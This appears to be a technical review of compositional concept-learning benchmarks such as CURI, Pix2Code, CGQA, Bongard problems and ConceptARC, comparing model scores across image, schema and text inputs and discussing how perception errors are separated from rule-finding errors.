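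The models in these experiments are small or at least a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how often the strongest current systems make such errors. But they show that a wrong answer on a puzzle with several objects has at least two possible explanations. The model may have the wrong rule, or it may have the right rule but be wrong about what is in the picture.

### Scenes with more objects

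All CURI scenes, in training and at test, contain two to five objects, so no split tests whether a learned concept extends to larger scenes. Wüst and colleagues tested this with two concepts, "all objects are cubes" and "all objects are metal and there is a grey object". For each concept, they kept an ordinary CURI support set and made 100 positive and 100 negative query scenes with five, eight or ten objects. In the negative scenes for "all objects are cubes", every object except one was a cube.

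| Query scenes | Baseline network, "all objects are cubes" | Baseline network, "all metal, one grey" |
|---|---|---|
| Original CURI scenes | 77.2% | 60.0% |
| 5 objects | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| 8 objects | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| 10 objects | 56.0% | 54.2% |

As scenes got bigger, the network's balanced accuracy on "all objects are cubes" fell from 77% to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the rule stayed the same. Pix2Code scored 100% at every size, since a program that checks each object works for any number of them.

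Not all of the drop comes from the number of objects, because accuracy had already fallen by 7 points with five objects, a number that occurs in ordinary CURI scenes. The probable cause of that fall is the new negatives, which differ from a positive scene in a single object. That object makes up a fifth of a scene with five objects but only a tenth of a scene with ten, so the difference would shrink in a network that averages over objects, even if the network had no trouble with the larger number itself. Using negatives in which half of the objects were not cubes would remove this effect and show how much the number matters by itself.

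The experiment also covers only two concepts, and the network began at 60% on one of them, so its score had little room to fall. The baseline trained for only 1,000 steps, and its accuracy on the cubes varied by 5 to 7 points between training runs. A fully trained network might generalise better. Still, CURI's scores don't measure this kind of generalisation, and someone who has understood "all objects are cubes" would not need to learn it again for ten objects.

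### Compositional Few-Shot Testing

CURI trains a new network for each split it compares. Liao and colleagues designed Compositional Few-Shot Testing to run several tests on a single trained network. They freeze the network's feature extractor after training and fit only a new classifier for each test. If the frozen features separate the familiar parts of an image, a few examples should be enough to learn a new combination.

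CGQA images consist of objects cut out of photographs, resized and placed at random in the cells of a two-by-two grid, with the other cells left black. COBJ uses ordinary photographs, cropped so that the chosen objects fill more of the picture. CGQA has 100 training classes in ten tasks, and COBJ has 30 classes in three tasks. The networks receive a separate label for each class and no label for its parts, so they have to learn from the images that "door and shirt" and "grass and shirt" share an object.

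There are five tests, three of new combinations and two for reference:

- **Systematicity:** new combinations of familiar concepts, with no more concepts than in training.
- **Productivity:** new combinations with more concepts, such as door, leaves, shirt and table after training on pairs.
- **Substitutivity:** familiar concepts with changed attributes, such as a green shirt after training on red shirts and green grass.
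- **Non-novel:** the combinations from training.
- **Non-compositional:** concepts that never appeared in training, as an intended lower limit.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the same kind of network trained either on the tasks one after another, with no protection against forgetting, or on all of them together.

| Test | CGQA, one after another | CGQA, together | COBJ, one after another | COBJ, together |
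|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel | 68.5 | 91.6 | 47.0 | 83.4 |
| Systematicity | 64.7 | 88.1 | 43.1 | 72.7 |
| Productivity | 65.4 | 85.9 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| Substitutivity | 61.3 | 69.7 | not available | not available |
| Non-compositional | 40.3 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 57.5 |

On CGQA, scores were less than 4 points lower on new combinations of familiar concepts than on the combinations from training, but at least 28 points lower on unfamiliar concepts. Similarly, CURI's relation network lost little of its score on random new concepts but most of it when a colour was missing from the training concepts.

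The reference tests work less well on COBJ. The network that learned the tasks one after another did better on unseen concepts than on new combinations of familiar ones. The same happened in 5 of Liao and colleagues' 14 COBJ results, although most of these differences are within the margin of error. Accuracy on unseen concepts is therefore not a reliable lower limit. Accuracy also depends on how easy the classes in a test are to tell apart, which has nothing to do with whether the network has seen them.

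The productivity scores have a similar problem, because longer combinations make some tests easier and others harder. On CGQA, 12 of the 14 results were higher for productivity than for systematicity, so the longer combinations were easier. Liao and colleagues suggest that having more concepts in an image can help a network understand it. With four objects in each image, a classifier has more chances to find one that distinguishes two classes, and may not need to recognise the whole combination. On COBJ, 13 of the 14 results were lower for productivity. In CURI, longer concepts were harder for the relation network than random ones.

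The network that learned everything together dropped the most on substitutivity, from 88.1% on systematicity to 69.7%, probably because it had come to rely on colour to recognise shirts. When Liao and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, the transformer did better on substitutivity than on the other two tests of new combinations. They attribute this to convolutional networks relying more on texture and colour, and transformers more on shape. If so, the score reflects which visual features an architecture relies on as well as its ability to recombine parts.

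A learner that can recombine concepts may still do poorly on new combinations because it has forgotten some of them. Liao and colleagues separated the concepts of the last training task from those of earlier tasks. With recent concepts, networks did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, but with older concepts the gap was larger. CURI's networks meet all their training concepts throughout training, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

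Liao and colleagues got mixed results from two methods that build networks from reusable modules, a design that might be expected to help with recombination. On CGQA, both did worse than simple training on one task after another under the same conditions. On COBJ, one of them, RPSnet, had the best systematicity score, 73.3%. It also had the best score on unseen concepts, 68.2%, so much of its lead probably came from better visual features in general.

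All of these tests assume that we know what a network has seen before, which is no longer true once it starts from a pretrained model. Liao and colleagues warned that pretrained models might already have been trained on some of the concepts. The 93.46% that Nguyen-Lam and colleagues report on CGQA's unseen concepts comes from a system built on a frozen vision transformer and a component that divides images into objects, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. The concepts do not appear in the ten training tasks, but the system may well have seen them in pretraining. The colour-binding split would have the same weakness with a current vision-language model, which has seen the word "purple" and purple objects many times before the first episode.

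## Images, symbolic descriptions and sounds

A learner can get an episode wrong because it has the wrong rule or because it misperceives the scenes. CURI helps distinguish these causes because it can present the same concept to a network as a picture, a list of objects or a short piece of music.

### One scene in three formats

Every CURI scene starts as a list of two to five objects, each with six properties. Vedantam and colleagues render this list as an image, pass it on directly as a schema, or convert it into sound with recorded clips of orchestral instruments. The concept's program runs on the list itself, so a scene has the same label in every format.

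| Property | Image | Schema | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour of the object | A word, such as "blue" | Instrument (grey is a trumpet, red a clarinet, blue a violin, green a flute, brown an oboe, purple a saxophone, cyan a French horn, yellow a guitar) |
| Shape | Cube, sphere or cylinder | A word | Whether the note gets louder, gets softer or stays constant |
| Size | Large or small | A word | Overall volume |
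| Material | Rubber or metal surface | A word | Whether a filter removes the high frequencies |
| Horizontal position | Place in the picture | A number | When the note plays |
| Vertical position | Place in the picture | A number | Pitch |

"All objects are purple" becomes a clip in which only saxophones play. "There is a blue object and all the others are cubes" becomes a clip with a violin note in which all the other notes follow the same loudness pattern.

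The network converts its input into a set of vectors, or lists of numbers. For a schema, it looks up a learned vector for each property value and combines these into one vector per object. For an image, ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, produces one vector for each of 80 patches. For a sound, the same type of network processes a spectrogram, which plots the frequencies present at each moment, and produces 38 vectors. The network then pools the vectors into a single point, and the prototypical method compares that point with the two prototypes.

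A schema network starts with one vector per object, with separate entries for colour and material. An image network starts with patches that may contain a whole object, part of one or empty floor. In a sound clip, two objects with the same horizontal position play at the same time, so the network has to work out which instrument has which pitch.

### Scores in each format

The table gives mean average precision (mAP), in per cent, measured with hard negatives. A network with average pooling only averages its vectors, whereas a transformer first updates each vector with information from the others.

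| Test concepts | Image, average pooling | Schema, average pooling | Image, transformer | Schema, transformer | Sound, average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in training | 58.1 | 57.4 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 23.5 |
| New, chosen at random | 56.7 | 54.6 | 60.8 | 59.8 | 22.7 |
| New pairs of colour and material (intrinsic) | 34.5 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 57.9 | 26.5 |
| New pairs of colour and position (extrinsic) | 59.4 | 53.4 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 25.7 |
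| New pairs of property and count | 48.5 | 55.0 | 32.4 | 40.7 | 13.4 |
| Average over all nine splits | 42.6 | 45.9 | 44.8 | 46.9 | 20.5 |

With average pooling, the image network scores almost 19 points lower than the schema network on new pairs of colour and material. Poor perception alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the image network scores slightly higher on the concepts it was trained on. Vedantam and colleagues point out that the schema provides a perfectly disentangled representation, whereas an image network has to learn to separate colour from material. It can do well in training without fully learning to do so if the training concepts never require certain combinations.

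The transformer almost removes the gap. It reaches 54.1% from images, so the images contain the necessary information and the same type of encoder can extract it. A perceptual explanation is still possible, because the image network could be poor at recognising materials and make up for it on concepts about position, which include many of CURI's most frequent concepts. A direct test would be to train a classifier to predict each object's material from the network's vectors.

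Images work best for new pairs of colour and position, where the image transformer has the highest score of all, 62.1%. Vedantam and colleagues attribute this to the convolutional encoder, which applies the same filters across the whole picture and so handles an object in a new place well. A schema network learns a separate vector for each position and starts with no information that position 7 is closer to position 6 than to position 1.

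On counting, replacing average pooling with a transformer lowers the score by 16 points for images and 14 for schemas, while replacing schemas with images lowers it by 7 or 8 points, depending on the pooling. The image transformer's 32.4% therefore reflects a weakness in the architecture more than a difficulty in recognizing the objects, at least on the 47 concepts in this test.

The schema network can score 55.0% even though averaging discards the number of objects, because with two to five objects, the proportion that are blue is nearly always enough to determine that number. For example, two blue objects out of five average to 40%, which no other number of objects can produce. The main exceptions are that one blue object out of two has the same average as two out of four, and that all scenes in which every object is blue have the same average. In an image, the average depends on how much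 of the picture the objects cover, and two large objects can cover as much as several small ones.

#### Why the sound scores are hard to interpret

Networks trained on sound average about 20% whichever way they pool their vectors. They score only 22% to 24% on the concepts they practised, and slightly higher on new pairs of colour and material, which makes no sense as a measure of composition. The networks had not learned the basic task well enough for the differences between splits to mean much, so these scores don't show that rules are harder to abstract from sound.

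The sound networks also had less training. The main paper gives 1 million training steps for every model, but the appendix gives 500,000 for sound. Each step used 8 episodes for images and sounds and 64 for schemas. A schema network therefore processed 64 million episodes in total, an image network 8 million and a sound network 4 million, all drawn from the same 500,000 episodes. Vedantam and colleagues chose the size of the object vectors by testing image networks and used the same size for sound.

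A fair test would train each network to the same score on practised concepts and then compare the networks on new ones. The current scores are most useful where the formats agree, as on the colour-binding split, where the image and schema networks do about equally badly. The schema contains the word "purple", so the failure to extend rules to purple objects can't come from misjudging colours in a picture.

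### Vision-language models on Bongard problems

Vision-language models learn from huge numbers of images and texts before their first episode. A Bongard problem contains a dozen pictures, and a model can misperceive any of them.

In *Bongard-OpenWorld*, the model decides whether a new photograph fits a concept such as "the top of a snow-covered mountain". The test set has 200 problems. Vompa and colleagues found that Phi 3.5 Vision did much worse on this benchmark than a simple method that compared averages of the model's own image representations. The model evidently extracted much of the relevant information from the photographs but failed to use it in its answers.

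Newer models are hard to compare with the published scores because the benchmark relies on web links for its images. *Retrieved Images as Visual Thought* (2026) obtained all the images for only 44 of the 200 problems. Each problem has two questions, so a model is scored on 88 answers, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

*Bongard-RWR+* uses abstract ideas from the handmade puzzles, so models can't rely on familiar subjects. Pawlonka and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 and early 2025 in two ways. In the first test, the models received the pictures and assigned a new picture to one of the two sides. In the second, InternVL2.5 described each picture separately, and the models received only the descriptions. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, also took the second test.

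The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%. The varied version uses pictures that look as different from each other as possible within each side. The similarity baseline compares the new picture or description with the examples, without reasoning about rules, and picks the side whose least similar example is closer to it.

| Input | InternVL2.5 78B | Qwen2-VL 72B | LLaVA-Next 110B | MiniCPM-o 2.6 8B | DeepSeek-R1 70B | Similarity baseline |
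|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 50 | 49 | 50 | 48 | not applicable | 52 |
| Descriptions | 57 | 58 | 54 | 51 | 57 | 49 |
| Pictures, varied version | 55 | 57 | 51 | 51 | not applicable | 59 |
| Descriptions, varied version | 67 | 67 | 61 | 53 | 70 | 54 |

The most informative comparison is between InternVL2.5's two scores on the varied version, 55% from the pictures and 67% from its own descriptions of them. The descriptions contained only what the model had recognised in the pictures, so part of its difficulty must lie in comparing a dozen pictures at once. A score from pictures alone would not reveal this, because it combines recognising what is in each picture, comparing the pictures and finding the rule.

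The best score from descriptions, 70%, doesn't show that the remaining errors are failures of reasoning either. InternVL2.5 wrote each description without knowing the rule, so its description of a street scene may leave out the angle that the puzzle depends on.

The same models did better when they could choose the rule from a list. InternVL2.5 picked the right rule 91% of the time from a list of two and 57% of the time from a list of sixteen, where guessing would give 6%. On the longer lists it got about 75% for rules about shape, size and branching but less than 50% for contour, rotation and angle. The last three depend on fine visual detail, which suggests that the model has trouble perceiving it. However, the wrong options came from other puzzles, so a model could often eliminate them without understanding the right rule.

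Ambiguity also affected scores. InternVL2.5 chose the correct rule out of sixteen 50% of the time when the pictures on each side were most alike and 62% of the time when they were most varied. Similar pictures fit more than one rule, as in the earlier example of the trees, and sharper vision wouldn't help a model choose between those rules.

These results are for old models. *RuleForge*, described earlier, reports GPT-6-Sol scores from October 2026, but on simple computer-drawn figures, which are very different from photographs. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a current model would improve on *Bongard-OpenWorld* or *Bongard-RWR+*.

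### ConceptARC as text and as images

Puzzles made of coloured grids can be described completely, unlike the photographs in some Bongard problems, so a solver can be given a description instead of the picture. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, a solver studies a few pairs of grids, before and after a hidden transformation, and must produce the "after" grid for a new input. ConceptARC, published in 2023 by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and two colleagues, has 480 simpler items of this kind, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

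Mitchell's group gave these items to three models from 2025 in both formats (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*). In the text version, each grid was a table of digits, with one digit for each colour. In the image version, the model received pictures of the grids. In both versions, the model had to state the rule in words and return the output grid as digits. The table gives the percentage of correct output grids when the model could write and run Python code and when it could not.

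| Solver | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73 | not tested | not tested |

Judged by their grids alone, the models could solve hardly any of the puzzles from images. But a grid counts as correct only if every cell matches, so a model that misjudges the width by one column fails, and models often got the size wrong. Python helped o3 mainly by letting it measure the picture with image-processing software. Without Python, more reasoning effort raised o3's score on text from 68.3% to 77.1% but did not improve its score on images.

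The researchers therefore also judged the stated rules by hand, sorting them into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image items and produced correct grids for 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The researchers found signs of visual error in 49% of o3's answers to image items, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

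In the text version, the error went the other way: about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle about "above and below", o3 picked out a colour because its digit was larger than the other colour's, which happened to be true in both examples. The digits were supposed to be arbitrary labels. Translating the puzzles into text therefore removed the visual difficulty but added cues that the images lack.

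Correcting for both effects brings the two formats much closer. If nearly all of o3's other correct grids in text came from the intended rule, it found and applied that rule on about 55% of the text items. It stated the intended rule on 40% of the image items, so the gap is about 15 points, compared with 46 points for correct grids. The 15-point figure is rough, because o3 also stated some intended rules in text and then produced a wrong grid.

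The judgements also have limits. Four annotators who classified the same 192 rules agreed on about 85% of them on average. Beger and colleagues had no rules from people who got the grid wrong, and they couldn't classify about 19% of the rules from people who got it right. In repeated text trials, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the items. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model approaches a puzzle, although the totals are stable.

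Even on text puzzles, a model can lose points for reasons unrelated to the rules. Claude Sonnet 4 often arranged the digits differently from the requested format. Accepting its alternative layouts raised its score on text without Python from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and gave them as text to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some concepts remained difficult even though the models didn't have to interpret images. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, produced 63.5% of the grids correctly. It reached 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid but 40% on ordering, 36% on "same or different" and 33% on counting. Each puzzle had ten test inputs, and every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

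Counting was also a weak point for image networks in CURI, but these models received digits instead of images, which rules out errors in recognising colours or measuring a picture. Text still isn't a perfectly clean test of reasoning, because a vertical line in a grid becomes a digit in the same place in several separate rows, and the model has to reassemble it.

### Current models on simple visual questions

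The strongest models of late 2026 interpret images far better than those in the ConceptARC study, but most of their simple mistakes still involve vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. An image accompanies 316 of the questions. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

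GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers correct. The stricter measure requires a model to be right four times in a row on all four variants. By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on the mathematical and procedural questions and 90% on the purely visual ones, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83% and 62%.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers from the 18 models. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each model and question, and the researchers spot-checked the labels by hand. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of perception errors at 72% and gave the same cause in 84% of cases. Both judges were among the models tested, so their agreement doesn't rule out shared errors.

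The 73% should be compared with 58%, the share of questions that contain an image. If the labels are right, models gave at least about twice as many wrong answers per question with an image as per question without one. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several mid-2026 models had got wrong, so a random sample of everyday questions would give a different percentage.

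Their experiment with reasoning effort is stronger evidence about the cause. When they reduced the effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and procedural questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. If the visual mistakes came from careless reasoning, more reasoning should have prevented many of them. People showed the reverse pattern, with the highest accuracy on the visual questions and the lowest on the mathematical and procedural ones.

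The exam barely tests whether a model can find rules, because nearly every question states exactly what to look for. Only four of the 136 groups of questions require the model to infer a pattern from examples. But its results matter for Bongard problems, because perceptual errors add up over many pictures. If a model misperceived each picture 3% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would make at least one mistake in about 33% of puzzles with twelve examples and one new picture. A learner that rejects every rule contradicted by an example would often discard the right one, but a learner that allows for occasional errors could still find it.

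A low score can't show which kind of learner a model is. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, and the best model reached 65.6% when allowed three attempts. The paper likewise cautions that accuracy alone does not isolate the cause of an error.

### Comparisons that separate seeing from reasoning

Four versions of the same episode would separate perception from rule-finding much better. The learner would receive either pictures or accurate descriptions, and would either have to find the rule or be given it.

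| Input | The learner has to find the rule | The learner receives the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Seeing, finding the rule and applying it | Seeing and applying the rule |
| Descriptions | Finding the rule and applying it | Applying the rule |

A learner that does badly with pictures even when given the rule has trouble either seeing what the pictures show or applying the rule. Testing it with the rule and symbolic descriptions instead of pictures shows which. A learner that does well when given the rule but badly otherwise has trouble finding the rule. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* tests vision-language models on the original Bongard pictures, both with and without the rule. CURI and the ConceptARC study compare pictures with symbolic descriptions when the learner must find the rule itself.

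Beger and colleagues conclude from their own results and from earlier work, including *Bongard in Wonderland* and *Bongard-RWR+*, that poor scores on Bongard problems come mainly from difficulties with vision. The evidence is good for ConceptARC, where 2025 models often stated the right rule for a picture and then drew the wrong grid. It is weaker for *Bongard-RWR+*. Descriptions of the pictures helped, but even the best model still got 30% of the varied puzzles wrong. InternVL2.5 also improved when it used its own descriptions, which shows that some of its errors came from comparing pictures whose contents it had already recognised.

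When a model answers nearly all of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, poor vision is a less likely explanation for a low Bongard score than it was in 2025. GPT-6-Sol rarely produced the right rule itself, but it usually recognised the rule in a list, which would have been very hard with poor vision. The wrong options were probably easy to eliminate, though, so some doubt remains about how much it saw.

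Benchmark builders could run all four versions most easily with generated scenes. CURI already has a schema for every image and a program for every concept, and the programs are easy to translate into English. For photographs, someone would first have to write descriptions that include every relevant detail without giving away the rule.

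## What the learner is given in advance

A schema lists the objects in a picture, so the network doesn't have to find them. Researchers may also help a learner with the rules before its first test episode by training it on written descriptions of concepts, building in functions such as "count", or starting from a model already trained on a large amount of web data. Any of this can raise the score on held-out concepts, and it changes what the score measures.

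### Written descriptions of the training concepts

CURI's main results come from networks that learn from labels alone. Such a network learns which scenes fit a hidden rule, but nothing tells it that the rule was "all objects are blue". In a second set of runs, Vedantam and colleagues also trained the networks to write out the rule. Training then maximises a sum of two terms:

$$
\sum_{(u,\,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{query}}} \log p(y \mid u, D_{\text{supp}}) \;+\; \alpha\,\log p(h \mid D_{\text{supp}})
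$$

The first term rewards correct labels for the query scenes. The second rewards the network for giving a high probability to the true program $h$ after seeing only the support set. The second term is weighted by $\alpha$, which is 0 in the main results, so the term has no effect there.

A small recurrent network generates the program one symbol at a time, predicting each symbol from the positive and negative prototypes and the symbols so far. The network needs the true programs only in training. At test, the model still classifies scenes by their distance from the two prototypes.

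The descriptions raised mAP by 2.8 ± 0.6 points on average and helped networks that received images more than those that received schemas. Vedantam and colleagues call this gain small compared with the remaining gap to the strong oracle, and conclude that the extra term isn't enough to make a network internalise the concept language.

One likely reason is that a network that correctly writes "all objects are purple and rubber" doesn't then check each query scene against that rule. Writing the rule can help only indirectly, by changing the embedding so that the prototypes contain more information about the rule.

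The second term also penalises differences in wording that don't matter. In the sample episode with three ways of writing "all objects are purple", an ideal learner would give them probabilities of about 43%, 43% and 14%, so it could give the exact string used as the training target no more than about 43%.

On the counting split, Vedantam and colleagues tried six values of $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 100 and found no statistically significant gain. This is weak evidence that descriptions don't help with counting, because the best network's score on that split had a standard deviation of about 5 points over three training runs. An improvement of 2.8 points would have been hard to detect.

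### Pix2Code

Pix2Code, which Wüst and colleagues published in 2024, has much more built in. It handles a new episode as follows:

1. An object detector converts each scene into a list of objects, with eight whole numbers for each object. The first four give its place in the picture, and the others give its size, colour, shape and material. A large purple rubber cube might become [40, 60, 80, 100, 1, 6, 0, 0].
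2. A second network estimates from the labelled lists which functions the rule is likely to use.
3. A search combines functions into programs, trying likely combinations first, until it finds a program that labels the support scenes correctly.
4. The system runs that program on the query scenes.

The search starts with a library of general functions, including "forall", "exists", "count", "and", "or" and "not", and functions for handling numbers and lists. During training, Pix2Code searches for programs that solve the training concepts and trains the second network on the programs it finds. It also generates practice tasks from its own functions. When a fragment appears in many programs, the system adds it to the library so that later searches can use it in a single step.

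For example, after training on randomly chosen CURI concepts, the library contained a function that tests whether every object $z$ has the value $y$ at place $x$ in its list:

$$
f_0(x, y):\;\text{for all objects } z,\;\; z[x] = y
$$

Counting from 0, colour is at place 5, so fixing $x = 5$ gives "all objects have colour $y$". Pix2Code had stored this as another function, along with the version where $y = 6$, the code for purple, which means "all objects are purple". Pix2Code therefore learns something from its training concepts, although it builds on parts that people chose.

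The table compares Pix2Code with the network from the CURI paper, both working from images. The first two number columns give balanced accuracy in per cent. "Comp" is the extra split from CURI's code page.

| Test concepts | Network | Pix2Code | Share of concepts for which Pix2Code found a program | Pix2Code's accuracy on those concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, chosen at random | 66.7 | 71.5 | 69% | 81.8 |
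| Boolean | 67.9 | 78.9 | 71% | 91.1 |
| Counting | 62.2 | 55.5 | 34% | 65.7 |
| Colour and position | 72.6 | 78.3 | 74% | 88.2 |
| Colour and material | 67.9 | 87.4 | 89% | 92.1 |
| Colour binding | 69.9 | 79.0 | 78% | 87.1 |
| Shape binding | 66.4 | 74.4 | 66% | 87.1 |
| Complexity | 65.2 | 72.4 | 82% | 77.4 |
| Comp | 67.6 | 74.8 | 68% | 86.5 |
| Median of the eight splits below the first row | 67.7 | 76.6 | | |

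#### When the search finds nothing

When the search runs out of time without finding a program, Wüst and colleagues score the concept at 50%, the expected result of guessing. On the counting split, Pix2Code found programs for about 16 of the 47 concepts. Those programs were 65.7% accurate, and the other 31 concepts counted as 50%, so the average is about 55%. The score therefore depends on both how often the search finds a program and how accurate those programs are.

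The rule is reasonable because a system with no answer can't reliably score above 50%. But when the search fails, a practical system could use another method, such as comparing the scene with the average positive example, and would probably do better than guessing. By contrast, the accuracy on solved concepts is biased upward because it leaves out the concepts that were too hard for the search.

On the complexity split, the search found a program for 82% of the long concepts, more than for concepts chosen at random, but those programs were only 77.4% accurate on new scenes. Many of them fitted the support set but were not the right rule. Pix2Code keeps only one program per episode, so unlike the two oracles it can't weigh several programs that fit.

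#### How much the object detector contributes

Wüst and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained detector on 2,000 images with labelled objects. This taught it to name every colour and shape, including those that a split holds out. The network from the CURI paper had no such labels and had to learn to recognise objects from the episodes.

The researchers also ran both systems on schemas for CURI and RelKP, which removes this difference. RelKP is their own set of flat coloured shapes with rules such as "there are two pairs of objects with the same shape". The scores are again balanced accuracy in per cent.

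| Test concepts | Network, images | Pix2Code, images | Network, schemas | Pix2Code, schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelKP, chosen at random | 59.7 | 90.1 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| CURI, chosen at random | 66.7 | 71.5 | 73.7 | 74.2 |
| CURI, median of eight splits | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 78.7 |

With schemas instead of images, Pix2Code's 30-point lead over the network on RelKP disappeared, and its lead on CURI's eight splits shrank from about 9 points to 3. Most of its advantage with images therefore comes from the detector, not from its way of finding rules. With schemas, Pix2Code still did better on six of the eight splits, by 9 points on colour and material, but the network led by 12 points on counting and 1 point on complexity.

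#### Two incompatible protocols

To save computing time, Wüst and colleagues used only 100 training concepts from each split. They trained the network for 1,000 steps, which took about 18 minutes, while Pix2Code trained for about 13.5 hours. With CURI's batch size for images, 1,000 steps are 8,000 episodes, but the original networks trained on 8 million.

The reported scores don't establish whether Pix2Code or the network is better on new random concepts. Pix2Code scored 71.5%, while the network scored 87% in the original experiments and 66.7% in the 2024 paper. The test averages also differ because Pix2Code got one support set for each test concept, so long concepts count as much as short ones, whereas CURI's own test episodes favour short ones.

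The comparison shows that built-in parts and labelled objects help a lot when there are few training concepts and little training. Finding out whether the advantage lasts would require running both systems on the full training set with similar amounts of computation.

### Solvers whose parts match the grammar

Pix2Code's starting functions have a lot in common with the grammar that generated CURI's concepts:

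| CURI's grammar | Pix2Code's starting functions |
|---|---|
| "for all" and "all" | forall |
| "exists" and "any" | exists |
| "and", "or", "not" | the same |
| Equal to, greater than | the same |
| Number of objects with a given value | count, after other functions have looked up the property |
| All objects except $x$ | no direct equivalent |

For a solver like Pix2Code, some of the splits hold out very little. The colour-binding split is the clearest case, since Pix2Code has a code for purple from the start. With unlimited time, its search would reach "all objects are purple" whatever the training concepts were. The split therefore mostly measures how long the search takes and how often a wrong program also fits the support set.

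Pix2Code's accuracy on the counting split depended heavily on the functions it was given. At first, "exactly three objects are blue" took a program of about nine pieces, because the program had to look up each object's colour, collect the colours in a list, count the blues and compare the result with 3. Each extra piece multiplies the number of programs to search. Wüst and colleagues then added four functions by hand, which count the objects of a given size, colour, shape or material. These shortened the same rule to about five pieces, and after one more round of training, accuracy rose from 55.5% to nearly 90%.

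This is good evidence that people can inspect and correct the system, as the researchers say, but it isn't evidence that the system learned to count in new combinations. The four functions do the same job as the counting operator in CURI's grammar, and the researchers added them after seeing which test the system failed. Pix2Code then only had to fill in a property value and a number.

Vedantam and colleagues wanted to find out whether models can acquire a language of thought when they train without access to the one that defines the concepts. Testing a solver that starts with most of that language can't settle this, but it can show whether search finds the right rule quickly when it has suitable parts. That is also worth knowing, since people presumably understand "and" and "all" before they see a CURI episode.

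Researchers could study the two questions together by varying how much of the grammar a solver starts with. Pix2Code's library includes a function, "fold", that goes through a list and updates a running result. Since "forall", "exists" and "count" can be built from "fold", a run without those three would show how much of the language the system can construct for itself.

The same pattern appears in the successor to Pix2Code, the system described earlier that combines fixed logical words with names from a vision-language model. On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of three tasks with computer-rendered scenes like CURI's, the InternVL3 models often left out the objects' sizes when describing scenes. Wüst and colleagues added functions that check an object's size relative to the others, and one model's accuracy rose from about 74% to 96%. For another model, Qwen3-VL, removing the words "red" and "gold", which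 had served as misleading shortcuts, raised accuracy by 13.3 points. Both changes relied on people's knowledge of these particular tasks.

### Pretrained models that propose rules

A large pretrained model can suggest rules without a list of functions. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* describes a system that does this for Bongard's original puzzles:

1. A vision-language model looks at the pictures and proposes twelve rules in ordinary language.
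2. For each rule, it writes Python programs that should tell the two sides of the puzzle apart.
3. Some programs have adjustable numbers. A program for "elongated" needs a threshold, for example, and an optimiser tunes it on the example pictures in 15 steps.
4. If a program labels at least 90% of the examples correctly, the system uses it to judge the rule. Otherwise, the model judges the pictures itself.

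On 99 of the puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone found 44 rules that both human raters accepted, and the full system found 51. With GPT-4o, the model alone found 24 and the full system found 31. People in an earlier study averaged 47. Both models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the two kinds of rule did complement each other. With Claude, programs did better on spatial puzzles, and rules in ordinary language did better on puzzles that need general concepts.

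Among other help, this system gets the correct rules of the three preceding puzzles in the prompts for six of its twelve proposals. This is useful because Bongard's puzzles often come in related groups. For example, the raters accepted the same answer for puzzles 36 and 37, that the triangle is above the circle. The model was given the rule for puzzle 36 as an example when it worked on puzzle 37. People who solve the puzzles in order have a similar advantage, but they have to work out the earlier rules themselves.

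When the model writes programs, it also gets a sample program from a pool written for 59 of the Bongard puzzles. The system picks the program whose rule is most similar to the proposed rule. The paper doesn't say whether the system excludes the program written for the puzzle being solved.

#### Checking for memorised answers

Bongard's puzzles have been in print since 1970, so a model trained on the web may have learned the answers. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* tests for this by swapping the positive and negative sides. After the swap, Claude's accuracy went from 83.5% to 83.8%, and GPT-4o's went from 77.5% to 77.1%. The paper concludes that memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' performance.

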